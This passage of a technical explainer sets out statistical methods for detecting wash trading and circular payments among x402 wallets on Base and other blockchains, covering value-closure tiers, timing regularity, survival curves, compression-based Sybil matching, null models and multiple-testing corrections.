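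Applied to payments, the test detects the three-wallet loop in which A sent 20 USDC to B, B sent 20 to C, and C returned 19.99 to A. A is down one cent, C is up one cent and B is unchanged, all within the limit of about 20 cents. But as a shortcut, the program removes trades only from the end, so the loop would fail every test if B had sent A an unrelated 5 USDC earlier in the same hour. Victor and Weintraud suggest testing every unbroken run of trades instead, which would be slower.

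They found wash trades worth $159 million, nearly half of it from accounts trading with themselves. They describe the total as a lower bound because their settings are strict. Lowering the required score from 100 to 10 would find more wash trades but could also flag someone who sells a token, quickly buys it back, and happens to deal with the same person both times. On IDEX, 193 of the 199 groups that passed the first step also contained trades that passed the second, as did 47 of 48 on EtherDelta.

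The test needs more care with payments than with trades, because genuine purchases can also leave everyone's dollar balance unchanged. The method ignores the order of trades within a window, so it is best to check that order separately.

### Following the money out of a cluster

None of these methods can find a loop if one side of it is missing from the data. In x402, the missing side is usually the return, because sellers send money onward in ordinary transfers rather than x402 payments. When Ling and colleagues drew a graph of settlements alone, they found almost no strongly connected core, and money flowed from payers to a few large recipients and seemed to stop there. The public tracker x402watch also has limited ability to find cycles because it collects only the payments that sellers receive, according to its *Wash Filter Methodology* (2026).

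Ling and colleagues therefore add two kinds of transfer to the graph: the funding that payers receive, and the onward transfers, or sweeps, that large recipients make. They call these recipients hubs. A cluster built on a shared funder then consists of the funder, the payers and the hub. The value-closure test asks whether the money that the cluster's payments move ever reaches anyone outside it. On this basis, they put every settlement on Base into one of three tiers:

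| Tier | Rule | Share of settlements | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no value leaves the cluster | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.86 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one cluster, but some value leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.42 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.84 million |

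Each settlement is classified separately, so if a hub has both outside customers and wallets with a shared funder, the outside customers' payments stay in the unattributed tier. That tier also contains payments within groups that the clustering failed to find, so it is not a count of real purchases. Only $187,861 of the tier's value demonstrably reached a service advertised in Coinbase's public x402 catalogue.

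Wallets that paid themselves account for 20.13 of the 21.20 percentage points in the fictitious tier. The rest, about 1.5 million settlements, comes from the four fully closed clusters, each with a closure ratio of 100%. Ling and colleagues confirmed this by tracing the hubs' ordinary USDC transfers as well as their x402 receipts. The largest hub returned all $422,064.04 of its receipts to the address that had funded its payers.

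The lnpay cluster comes close to that. Its funder put in 10,000 USDC, and none of the 337 wallets that it supplied paid an outside seller. The hub received $415,765 and sent $408,848 back to the funder:

closure ratio = 408,848 / 415,765 = 98.34%.

The hub received about 42 times the funder's 10,000 USDC, which suggests that the same dollars circulated many times. Dividing the returns by the original 10,000 would give a meaningless ratio of more than 4,000%. The wallets in the group received $1,261,430 in x402 payments, all but $314 of it from one another.

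The remaining $6,917 left the cluster, so Ling and colleagues class lnpay's payments as internal. This strict rule makes the fictitious tier a safe lower bound, but the split between the first two tiers is very sensitive to the closure ratio required. If 98% were enough, lnpay alone would raise the fictitious share from 21.20% to 44.28%. The two tiers' combined share would remain 84.98%.

The combined share depends on the clusters being right. Ling and colleagues looked for evidence beyond a shared funder and found it for the three largest internal clusters. In the cluster around the service t54, 70.33% of the payers made their first payment on the same day, and fewer than 1% of 29.5 million settlements went to outsiders. In another, called ainalyst, money returned to the hub 16 seconds after it funded a payer, and only 1,139 settlements went to outsiders, while nearly 8.9 million stayed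 inside the cluster. If the payers in every internal cluster without this extra evidence were independent customers, the combined share would fall to 72.38%.

A more basic objection to reading a closed loop as false activity is that real sales can also produce one. A company that funds its customers' agent wallets could also sell those agents a service and move the takings back to its own account. The customers would be real, but the blockchain would show only a loop. Ling and colleagues point out that x402 itself never sends a seller's receipts back to the payer's funder, so someone has to add that transfer deliberately. Even so, "fictitious" is safest as a description of where the money went on the blockchain, because a loop does not establish that nobody received a service.

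### Cycles that contracts produce by design

Many contracts return money as part of their normal work. The analyst should label these returns before counting anything as unusual.

| Design | What the log shows | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Flash loan | Money leaves a lender and returns in the same transaction | Both transfers have the same transaction hash |
| Ordinary loan | A borrower takes money and later repays it with interest | The lending contract writes borrowing and repayment events |
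| Collateral or liquidity withdrawal | A user takes back a deposit, and may deposit it again later | The contract's deposit and withdrawal events, often with a receipt token moving the other way |
| Escrow void or reclaim | A payer gets money back before it reaches the seller | The escrow contract's calls and events |
| Failed-order refund | A payer gets money back after a purchase fails | A refund event or a shared order number |

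A flash loan needs no collateral because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays within it. The delay between borrowing and repayment is therefore zero, so a flash loan matches any time window. *Rolling in the Shadows* (2024) finds these loans by looking for the FlashLoan event that two large lenders, Aave and Balancer, write. Searching for one event name misses some lenders' loans. *Towards A First Step to Understand Flash Loan and Its Applications* (2020) used three patterns to find 76,303 flash loans in about a billion Ethereum transactions, and 48% of them came from another service, Uniswap V2.

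Removing only the flash loan and its repayment is better than removing the whole transaction, which may also contain wash trades. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) describes how a trader can fund wash trading with a flash loan, for which lenders then charged between almost nothing and 0.09%.

Repeated deposits can also look like cycles. If someone withdraws collateral from a lending contract and soon deposits it again, the withdrawal and the second deposit match perfectly. The same thing happens when a buyer retries a failed purchase. If the buyer pays 50 USDC into escrow, gets it back, and pays 50 again four minutes later, the matching rule will pair the refund with the second payment and report a cycle. To avoid this, the analyst should label refunds from the contract's events before running the match.

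Refunds are becoming a standard part of x402. The original fixed-price scheme has no refund step, and according to a draft published through the IETF, the internet standards body, auditors have no standard way to tell whether a refund followed a completed payment. x402's newer authCapture scheme, specified in *Scheme*, can hold the buyer's money in escrow. Before the seller receives the money, the party managing the payment can void the payment, or the buyer can reclaim the money after a deadline. After the seller receives it, the managing party can issue a refund.

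The escrow system that Coinbase and Shopify launched on Base has the same three operations. Base explains that a refund may come from the seller, from another address the merchant controls, or from the operator that manages the payment. A search that requires the same counterparty in both directions will miss refunds from the last two, so it is better to match refunds to payments using the escrow contract's records.

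Escrow deadlines also affect the choice of time window. Fortytwo's x402 escrow contract lets its administrator set the wait before a refund anywhere from five minutes to 24 hours. A ten-minute window will include these refunds under some settings and miss them under others. If many delays are only slightly longer than the contract's deadline, the deadline probably explains them.

Labelled cycles should stay in the table, with counts both including and excluding them. A program that takes out and repays the same loan every half hour is using the contract as intended, but the repetition may still be worth explaining. In the example of W and Q, suppose Q offers no loans, deposits or escrow, and none of its events marks a refund. Then no labels apply, and the count remains 31 of 40.

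## Measuring regularity in timing, amounts and sequences of actions

In the worked example, wallet W returned 27 of its 31 matched withdrawals after exactly four minutes and the other four after eight. Such a steady delay is a clue to how W works, but the count of 31 doesn't capture it. Analysts look for regularity in when a wallet pays, how long it stays in use, how much it pays, and the order of its actions. Each measure has a simple formula but can badly mislead analysts about an ordinary wallet.

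### What is normal for a legitimate agent

Most methods for spotting fake activity come from markets where the honest participants were people. Ling and colleagues list several, including checks for identical trade sizes, round numbers and machine-like intervals, and explain why they work less well on x402. An honest x402 buyer is a program, so it may pay at any hour, very often, and on a timer. Identical amounts are also normal, because sellers tend to post fixed prices. Levine gives the example of Firecrawl, which charges one cent per web-scraping query.

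Timers are common in software for AI agents too. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, a program for running such agents, triggers their posts at a fixed interval, 30 minutes by default.

Ling and colleagues give very regular timing some weight. A program that buys what it needs will usually have somewhat uneven gaps between transactions because its needs vary, while a script that serves no demand can keep its gaps equal for months. But an honest agent on a timer also has equal gaps, so they do not treat regular timing as decisive.

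### Gaps between payments

The usual measure of timing is the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between payments:

CV = σ / μ

Here μ is the mean gap and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Equal gaps give a CV of 0. If payments arrive at random, with the same chance in every second regardless of earlier payments, the standard deviation equals the mean and the CV is about 1. Higher values indicate bursts with long pauses between them.

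Gaps of 60, 60, 61, 59 and 60 seconds have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 0.63, so their coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 0.01. Gaps of 5, 240, 12, 600 and 43 seconds have a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 227, so their CV is about 1.26.

With only five gaps, 1 is the wrong benchmark. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, show that *n* random gaps have a CV of about √((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)), and that *n* gaps of any kind cannot exceed √(*n* − 1). For five gaps, these values are 0.82 and 2. Kim and Jo therefore rescale the CV, which they write as *r*:

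*A* = (√(*n* + 1) *r* − √(*n* − 1)) / ((√(*n* + 1) − 2) *r* + √(*n* − 1))

*A* is −1 when the gaps are equal, 0 when they vary as much as expected at random, and 1 when they vary as much as possible. The two examples score −0.98 and 0.42.

The CV can also mislead when there are plenty of payments. All three schedules in this table come from a program that follows its timer perfectly:

| Schedule | CV | Why | Better measurement |
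|---|---|---|---|
| A withdrawal every 30 minutes, returned four minutes later | 0.73 | Gaps alternate between 4 and 26 minutes | Gaps between withdrawals only: CV of 0 |
| A payment every 60 seconds, with one 12-hour outage in 1,001 gaps | 13.2 | One huge gap dominates the standard deviation | Share of gaps equal to the median: 99.9% |
| Three payments a second, on a blockchain with a block every two seconds | 2.24 | Six payments share each timestamp | Payments per minute: always 180 |

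The third schedule is a real problem in the Base data of Ling and colleagues, which come from a period of two-second blocks.

Stadlan, Birkett and Rife (2026), in *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives*, propose a measure that depends less on a few extreme gaps. It starts from the ratio

(Q99 − Q50) / (Q75 − Q50)

where Q99 is the gap length that 99% of gaps do not exceed, and Q75 and Q50 have the corresponding meanings. Random arrivals give 5.64, and a higher ratio indicates bursts. Stadlan and colleagues show that the CV falls below 1 for some patterns with very long pauses, wrongly suggesting regularity, and that a measure based on it can be unreliable even with thousands of gaps. Their ratio is a poor choice for finding timers, however. If a script keeps to its schedule, Q75 often equals Q50 and the formula divides by zero.

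A high CV is weak evidence that a person is involved. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study of a forum for AI agents, Li (2026) reasoned that an agent left alone posts on a timer, while a person who prompts it breaks the rhythm. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, he labelled 15.3% as autonomous (CV below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (CV above 1.0). These thresholds are doubtful for the least active agents. Five posts have four gaps, and by Kim and Jo's formulas four random gaps have a CV of about 0.77, while the highest possible value is 1.73. An agent with five posts therefore cannot fall into Li's most irregular category, above 2.0.

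*Form Without Function* (2026), by contrast, found irregular timing, with a CV well above 0.7, in 99 of the 100 most active Moltbook agents that were still active near the end of its data. But 26% of the gaps between messages were shorter than a second, too short for people to have been typing them, so the likely explanation is software that works through a batch and then waits. Li counted only posts, while *Form Without Function* also counted comments, which often react to other agents.

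*Autoreflection* (2026) lists more reasons an agent might act off schedule, such as a retry after an error, a limit on how often it may call a service, or a laptop that shuts down. A script with a random delay can also have a CV of 1.

### Time of day

People sleep, so payments that depend on people should follow a daily rhythm. Ling and colleagues measure this with the hour-of-day amplitude. One way to calculate it is to draw each payment as an arrow of length 1 on a 24-hour clock face, pointing at the time of the payment. The analyst then joins the *n* arrows end to end and measures the distance *L* from the start of the first to the tip of the last:

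amplitude = 2*L* / *n*

The amplitude ranges from 0, when payments are spread evenly around the clock and cancel out, to 2, when they all come at the same time of day. Three payments at 10:00, 12:00 and 14:00 give *L* = 2.73 and an amplitude of 1.82. A wallet that pays at a steady rate for 16 waking hours and stops for eight has an amplitude of 0.83. The payer's time zone makes no difference, because the busy hours can fall anywhere in the day.

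Among payers with at least 50 settlements, Ling and colleagues found a median amplitude of 0.79 for those who paid services advertised in the public x402 catalogue, 0.08 for those in the fictitious tier and 0.12 for those in the internal tier. They measure how well amplitude separates the groups using the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen payer of an advertised service has a higher amplitude than a randomly chosen payer from the other group. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.85 against the fictitious group and 0.78 against the internal group. The second figure is lower because some internal payers have a strong rhythm, with 7.4% scoring above 1.5. They suggest that some of this traffic may serve real human demand.

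Even payments at random times have an amplitude above 0, because a limited number of arrows rarely cancel exactly. The size of this floor can be worked out as follows:

1. Each arrow has a horizontal and a vertical part. If its direction is random, each part has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/2.
2. The variances of independent arrows add up, so each part of the total has a variance of *n*/2.
3. For large *n*, both parts are close to normally distributed. The length *L* then follows what statisticians call a Rayleigh distribution, with a mean of √(*n*/2) × √(π/2), or √(π*n*)/2.
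4. Multiplying by 2/*n* gives a mean amplitude of √(π/*n*).

For 50 payments, this is √(3.14/50), or about 0.25. Under the same distribution, 5% of wallets would exceed an amplitude of about 3.46/√*n* by chance.

| Random payments | Mean amplitude | Exceeded by 5% of wallets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

An amplitude of 0.4 is therefore unremarkable for a wallet with 50 payments, but very strong evidence of uneven payment hours for one with 1,000. An analyst who tests thousands of wallets also needs a stricter limit than the one in the last column, because a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag many wallets.

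The medians for the fictitious and internal groups are well below 0.25, so a typical payer in these groups must have made far more than 50 payments or spaced them more evenly than chance would. If payment times were random, the average amplitude would fall to 0.08 only with about 500 payments. The groups may therefore differ in how many payments their members made as well as in rhythm, and fewer payments alone would raise the amplitude.

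Neuroscientists have the same problem when they measure whether brain cells fire in time with a brain wave. *Impaired recruitment of dopamine neurons during working memory in mice* used only cells with at least 50 spikes and compared equal numbers of spikes from each condition. An analyst could do likewise by drawing 50 payments at random from every wallet. *Quantifying Neural Oscillatory Synchronization* instead uses a correction. With *R* standing for half the amplitude, it is:

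corrected *R*² = (*nR*² − 1) / (*n* − 1)

For a wallet with 50 payments, this only lowers an amplitude of 0.79 to 0.75. Small samples therefore can't explain the high median for payers of advertised services, although they may have affected the AUC.

Bursts are a more serious problem, because the floor is valid only if payments are independent. An agent that makes 50 payments during one afternoon's task has an amplitude close to 2 even if it has no daily rhythm. A safer test counts each hour of activity once, however many payments it contains, and requires activity on many different days.

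A script can produce any amplitude. If it runs once a day at 03:00, its amplitude is 2, higher than almost any person's. If it also runs at 15:00, the arrows point in opposite directions and cancel out, so the amplitude is 0. A plain chart of payments by hour would immediately show either schedule.

Combining wallets can also hide a rhythm. The payments arriving at lnpay's collecting address have an amplitude of 0.010, and those at t54's have 0.032. These low amplitudes alone would prove little, because a service with customers in every time zone also looks flat even if each customer sleeps at night. Ling and colleagues therefore measure each payer separately. A strong rhythm in one payer's record still does not prove that a person made the payments, since an agent that works only when its owner asks for something will be active when its owner is.

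### How long wallets stay in use

A survival curve shows what share of wallets remain active for at least a given time after their first payment. Its shape can be more useful than any single point. Ling and colleagues divide the share of payers active for more than four weeks by the share active for more than one week:

| Payers | Active on one day only | Four-week to one-week ratio | Median active span |
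|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious tier | 2.13% | 0.94 | 220 days |
| Internal tier | 2.09% | 0.80 | 48 days |
| Advertised services | 6.08% | 0.59 | 16 days |

The common rule of thumb that a wallet used once is a bot does not work on x402. Of all payers on Base, 72.64% were active on only one day, so the rule would flag most of the network. It would also miss about 98% of the payers in the fictitious and internal tiers. This makes sense because an operator who has funded hundreds of wallets has little reason to abandon them after a day, while customers of real services try something, use it for a while and leave.

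The end of the data can distort the ratio. Suppose 60 wallets stay active for more than a week and 30 of them for more than four weeks, which gives a ratio of 0.50. If 20 of the 60 made their first payment less than four weeks before the end of the data, nobody can yet know whether they will last that long. Leaving them out gives 30 out of 40, or 0.75.

Persistence also depends heavily on how active an address is. Bitquery checked which Base addresses that received payments in July 2026 did so again in August. Of those with one to nine payments, 4.6% returned, compared with 71.1% of those with 10 to 99 and 96.8% of those with at least 1,000. Groups with different activity levels will therefore have different survival curves even if they are otherwise alike, so it is best to compare addresses with similar numbers of payments.

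Another problem is that a survival curve treats each wallet as independent evidence. If one operator switches off 300 wallets on the same day, the curve falls sharply because of a single decision. Plotting one line per cluster would avoid this if the clusters are correct.

### Repeated amounts, round numbers and first digits

A simple measure of repeated amounts is the probability that two payments, picked at random from a wallet's record, have the same amount:

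*D* = Σ *pᵢ*²

Here *pᵢ* is the share of payments that have amount *i*. Suppose a wallet makes ten payments: six of 0.01 USDC, two of 0.02, one of 0.05 and one of 0.10. Then *D* = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42. If every payment has the same amount, *D* is 1.

Two cases from Bitquery's September 2026 investigation show that repeated amounts may be a poor guide to whether activity is unusual. On the Polygon blockchain, 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent cycled between a few hundred paying addresses and a few dozen receiving ones. On Base, one wallet made 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, at 183,820 different prices. *D* is 1 for the Polygon payments and probably low for the Base wallet, which made an average of 72 payments at each price. A search for repeated amounts would therefore flag the Polygon payments but could easily miss the Base wallet.

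Yet in both cases the same relationship repeats millions of times. The amount is the least surprising part of the Polygon pattern, because one cent is a common price. The cycling of money among a small set of addresses is much harder to explain as ordinary shopping. The Base wallet made about three purchases a second, day and night, and never paused for more than a few minutes. A search for refunds or loops would find almost nothing in the Base case, because the receiving address made only six payments in the whole period.

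The wallet paid 183,820 different prices on Base, and its typical payment was about 0.7 cents. USDC amounts are whole multiples of a millionth of a dollar, so at least one of those prices must have been 18 cents or more. Many small charges and a few much larger ones would fit a service that bills by usage, such as the length of an AI model's answer, but a script that picks random amounts could produce the same spread.

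Round payment amounts are easy to test for, but how often a wallet makes them is meaningful only in comparison with other wallets that buy from similar sellers. One cent is 10,000 of USDC's smallest units, so if every digit were random, only one payment in 10,000 would be a whole number of cents. A wallet with 60 such payments out of 100 has 6,000 times that rate but is still ordinary, because sellers often set prices in whole cents.

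A recurring amount is usually more informative when it is not round. Two wallets that both pay 0.013847 USDC probably use the same seller or run the same program, while two that both pay 0.01 USDC may have nothing in common.

Benford's law concerns first digits. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, low first digits are more common than high ones, and the expected share of first digit *d* is:

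P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

This gives expected shares of 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Auditors use the law to look for invented figures, and Ling and colleagues include it among the established tests for scripted amounts. To measure the misfit, an analyst can average the absolute difference between the observed and expected shares over the nine digits. The one-cent payments on Polygon all begin with 1, so the share for 1 is 69.9 percentage points above its expected value, and the shares for the other eight digits are 69.9 points below theirs in total. The average difference is 139.8/9, or 15.5 points.

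That is a very large deviation, but any seller with one fixed price would cause one. Prices between five and nine cents never begin with 1, so they deviate from the law whether or not the sales are real. A script can also satisfy the law by choosing its amounts from a suitable distribution. First digits are of little use for small purchases at posted prices. They may be more helpful for large transfers among many parties, where the amounts vary widely and nobody has set them in advance.

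### Comparing sequences of actions

Two wallets controlled by the same program may show the same actions in the same order, even if they have never paid each other. To look for this, an analyst turns each wallet's history into a string of symbols and measures how similar the strings are.

*Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (Bartnicki and Chudziak, 2026) represents each transaction with three symbols. The first places the time since the previous transaction in one of 16 ranges, from the same block to more than 30 days. The second describes how the transaction ran, including how many calls it made to other contracts and whether any failed. The third identifies the contract function it called, with one shared symbol for everything outside the 100 most common functions.

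They then compare strings with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Gzip saves space by replacing a repeated passage with a short reference to its earlier appearance. If two wallets follow the same routine, the second string adds little to the compressed size of the first. The normalised compression distance between strings *x* and *y* is:

NCD(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

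*C*(*x*) is the compressed size of *x*, and *xy* is *x* followed by *y*. Suppose *x* compresses to 100 bytes and *y* to 120. If the joined string compresses to 130 bytes, the distance is (130 − 100)/120 = 0.25, and the wallets are alike. If it compresses to 210 bytes, the distance is 0.92, and the wallets share very little.

Bartnicki and Chudziak tested the method on Ethereum wallets with labels from before 13 May 2022. Some belonged to ordinary users and some were arbitrage bots, which profit from price differences. The rest were Sybil wallets, which one party runs to pose as many users, here to collect more of a token giveaway. The researchers first removed about a quarter of the transactions, because these were with contracts that would reveal a wallet's type. In each of ten runs, they took 300 wallets of each type and guessed a wallet's type from its nearest neighbour. Random guessing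 would be right 33.3% of the time.

| Symbols used | Compression distance | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 52.1% | 74.8% |
| Timing and function | 56.0% | 80.1% |
| Timing, function and how the transaction ran | 70.3% | 79.5% |

XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that learns from labelled examples, was more accurate throughout, so compression is mainly worth using when no labels exist. With all three symbols, about 75% of a Sybil wallet's ten nearest neighbours were also Sybil wallets, compared with a third of wallets in the whole sample. The share would be lower where Sybil wallets are rarer.

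They also report that 92.2% of Sybil wallets had at least one other Sybil wallet among their ten nearest neighbours. This is less impressive than it looks, because ten wallets chosen at random from the sample would include at least one Sybil wallet with a probability of 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98.3%.

They also tested disguised Sybil wallets, altering the timing of transactions, adding unrelated ones and swapping neighbouring ones. At the highest level of disguise, compression still recognised 98.1% of these wallets, compared with 81.6% for XGBoost. But with no disguise both methods recognised 100%, although neither came close to that accuracy in the main experiment. This is probably because each disguised wallet's original was among the examples available for comparison. If so, the test shows only that a disguised wallet can be matched to its original, which is much easier than identifying it from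 other wallets run by the same person.

Behaviour also changes over time. Bartnicki and Chudziak's matching accuracy fell from 69.3% within the same period to 61.9% when they searched the first halves of wallets' histories for matches to the second halves of others.

The order of actions may matter less than how often each kind occurs. Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Modeling Decisions in Blockchain Analytics*, trained a model to read transactions in order and then shuffled them. The model kept more than 95% of its score, so it had relied mostly on the frequency of each kind of transaction. In the same study, the gaps between transactions were spread equally widely over the 16 ranges for Sybil wallets and arbitrage bots. Direct matching remains the better tool for extract-and-refund cycles, which are defined partly by the order of actions.

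The method needs different symbols for x402. Under the usual payment scheme, nearly every payment calls the same function of the same USDC contract, so two of the three symbols would barely vary and unrelated payers would look almost identical. Symbols for the recipient, amount and direction of each payment would carry more information, but the accuracy figures from Ethereum would no longer apply. Even with well-chosen symbols, two strangers who install the same agent software may innocently leave very similar histories.

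Gzip also works poorly on long histories because it can refer back only about 32 kilobytes. It would miss most of the repetition between two wallets with millions of payments each, so the analyst would have to compare shorter samples.

Comparing every pair of wallets quickly becomes impractical as the number of wallets grows. A laptop took about 90 seconds to compare the 404,550 pairs among 900 wallets. At that speed, comparing all 491,587 x402 payers on Base with one another would take more than 300 days. Comparing one suspicious wallet with all the others would take less than two minutes.

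## Testing whether a repetition is more than chance

In the invented example, wallet W made 40 withdrawals from contract Q and returned 31 of them within ten minutes, each time to within 1% of the amount. W also pays Q at other times, so some of the 31 matches could be coincidences. To estimate how many matches to expect by chance, an analyst needs a null model, which describes what the data would look like without the suspected pattern. The analyst then calculates the p-value, the probability of getting at least 31 matches if the null model is true.

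Whether a repetition appears to be more than chance depends heavily on which null model the analyst chooses. *Temporal Networks* (2011), a review of research on networks whose links have times attached, concludes that no single null model suits every purpose, because events can be related in several ways and over several time scales.

### Choosing a null model

Four null models are useful for a log of payments:

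| Null model | What stays as it was in the data | What a low p-value rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Independent arrivals | The number of withdrawals and payments | Coincidence caused by volume alone |
| Shuffled return times | The times at which W pays, and the set of amounts | A habit of paying soon after withdrawing, in amounts unrelated to the withdrawal |
| Shifts by whole days | The order, amounts and times of day of all payments | A daily rhythm that withdrawals and payments share |
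| Comparison group | Whatever similar wallets normally do | The ordinary business of the contract |

The independent-arrivals model assumes that each of W's 120 payments is equally likely to fall at any moment of the 30 days, regardless of what W has just withdrawn. The model needs only a short formula, but few real wallets pay at a constant rate, so a test can easily reject it for that reason alone, even if the payments don't depend on the withdrawals.

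To shuffle return times, the analyst keeps W's withdrawals and the 120 times at which W paid Q fixed, randomly reassigns the 120 amounts to those times, and counts the matches. Repeating this thousands of times shows how the count varies. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) explains that such a shuffle keeps the values but destroys their order.

In W's case, 33 withdrawals have one payment in the following ten minutes and two have two payments. (The withdrawal with no return shares its window with another, so it adds nothing.) Of the 120 payments, 35 are within 1% of 50 USDC. After a shuffle, a single payment therefore matches with probability 35/120, and at least one of two payments matches with probability 1/2. The expected number of matches is

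33 × 35/120 + 2 × 1/2 = 10.6.

Under independent arrivals, the expected number of matches would be less than one. The shuffle gives many more because it preserves W's usual pattern of paying Q soon after withdrawing, and tests only whether the amounts correspond. W's 31 matches are far above both figures, but eight matches from another wallet could look extraordinary under independent arrivals and normal under the shuffle.

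The analyst could also swap payment times among all the wallets that use Q. That would remove W's own habits, including any bursts of activity. *Effects of temporal correlations on cascades* (2014) notes the same effect for a similar shuffle. However, *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) warns that naive shuffling destroys the resemblance between neighbouring observations and so produces too many false positives. *Randomized reference models for temporal networks* (2018) catalogues shuffles by the features each one keeps.

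Shifting W's payments in time alters the data less. The analyst moves them all one day later, wraps the last day round to the first, and counts the matches again, then repeats this for every whole-day shift up to 29 days. Payments that W usually makes at 10:00 stay at 10:00, so a shared daily rhythm produces as many matches in the shifted data as in the original. Shifts of a few minutes would not work. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) found that small shifts leave two series partly aligned. If W's payments moved by two minutes, most of its returns would still fall inside the ten-minute window.

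Thirty days of data give only 30 positions, including the original, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/30, or about 0.033. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) states this limit for shift tests in general. The test is also valid only if shifting would make no difference to a wallet without the pattern. A wallet that doubled its activity halfway through the month fails this condition.

*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) compares the middle part of one series with parts of the other that are up to *N* steps earlier or later, without wrapping the data round. If *m* of the 2*N* + 1 positions, counting the original, give at least as strong a match as the original, the p-value is at most *m*/(*N* + 1). This holds for any measure of matching, provided that the statistical behaviour of the shifted series does not change over time. In 1,000 simulations of unrelated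 series that tended to stay in one state for a while, a standard test usually found a relationship, while the shift test found one in ten simulations. The shift test detected a real relationship in 869 of 1,000 simulations. With daily data, reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires shifts of up to 19 days in each direction, so 60 days of data would leave 22 in the middle part.

The shift test fails on a perfectly regular wallet. If a program withdraws 50 USDC every half hour and returns it four minutes later, every whole-day shift gives the same number of matches as the original data, and the p-value is 1. Two unrelated timers would produce the same data. The best evidence then comes from irregularities. If a withdrawal is late one day and its return is late by the same amount, the two are probably connected.

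The analyst runs the same matching rule on a comparison group of other wallets that use Q about as often as W. Suppose 12 of 1,000 such wallets have at least 31 matches. Including W, that makes 13 of 1,001, for a p-value of 0.013. This is much larger than the p-values from the formulas, because the comparison includes everything about Q that makes returns common. If many wallets in the group run the same odd program as W, however, W will look normal, so the analyst should exclude wallets with the same funder as W.

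Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, discusses the choice between a theoretical null model and one estimated from the data in studies that test thousands of genes at once. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* reports that the estimated null fitted better in one of Efron's examples, a breast cancer study, and that different choices can lead to substantially different results.

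### Calculating the chance of a match

With independent arrivals, the calculation for W has four steps:

1. Thirty days contain 4,320 periods of ten minutes, so W makes 120/4,320 = 0.0278 payments in an average period.
2. Suppose that one in ten payments by ordinary customers of Q is within 1% of 50 USDC. The average period then contains 0.00278 payments that would match.
3. Over 40 withdrawals, the expected number of matches is λ = 40 × 0.00278 = 0.11.
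4. The number of rare, independent coincidences roughly follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of three or more is 1 − e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2), or about 0.0002.

The one-in-ten share comes from other customers because W's own payments include the suspected returns. Using W's own share, 35 in 120, would raise the expected number of matches to 0.32, but the probability of 31 matches is below 10⁻⁴⁵ either way. Such a figure should not be taken literally, but it shows that W's payments do not arrive independently of its withdrawals, which is already obvious from the four-minute delays.

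The details matter more for a wallet with three matches. If it withdraws and pays only during the same eight hours of each day, its payments are three times as dense in those hours. The expected number of matches rises to 0.33, and the probability of three or more rises 23-fold to 0.005.

### Testing many wallets at once

A probability of 0.0002 is small for one wallet but not for a whole network. If all 491,587 payers that Ling and colleagues found on Base had the same activity as W and no real cycles, about 100 of them would have three or more matches:

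| Matches | Probability for one wallet | Expected false alarms in 491,587 wallets |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.105 | 51,700 |
| At least 2 | 0.0057 | 2,800 |
| At least 3 | 0.00021 | 103 |
| At least 4 | 0.0000058 | 2.9 |
| At least 5 | 0.00000013 | 0.063 |
| At least 6 | 0.0000000024 | 0.0012 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false alarm to 5%, each wallet's p-value must be at most 0.05/491,587, or about 0.0000001. Five matches just miss this limit, so a wallet needs six. Five would just meet it under an exact calculation that allows at most one match per withdrawal, but requiring six is safer than letting the result depend on the choice of approximation.

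The analyst can also use the table to check the null model. If the model is right, about one wallet in ten should have at least one match, and about one in 170 should have two or more. If a third of ordinary wallets have a match, the model is wrong for most of the network, and its small p-values cannot be trusted. Real wallets differ in activity, so the analyst has to calculate a separate λ for each.

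Shuffling takes a lot of computation at this scale. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that if *b* of *w* random shuffles give at least as many matches as the real data, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*w* + 1). With 999 shuffles, none of which reaches W's count, the p-value is 0.001. Meeting the Bonferroni limit would take at least 9.8 million shuffles for each wallet. Some software reports a p-value of zero when no shuffle reaches the real count. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) calls this especially worrying when the p-values are then corrected for multiple tests, because a zero passes any threshold.

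Bonferroni is suitable when a single false accusation would be costly. An analyst who only wants a list of wallets to investigate can accept a few errors, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits their expected share of the list. For a limit of 5%, it works as follows:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Give the p-value in position *k* the limit 0.05 × *k*/*m*.
3. Find the last position at which the p-value is within its limit.
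4. Flag the wallet in that position and every wallet above it.

Here is an example with ten wallets:

| Position | p-value | Limit | Within limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
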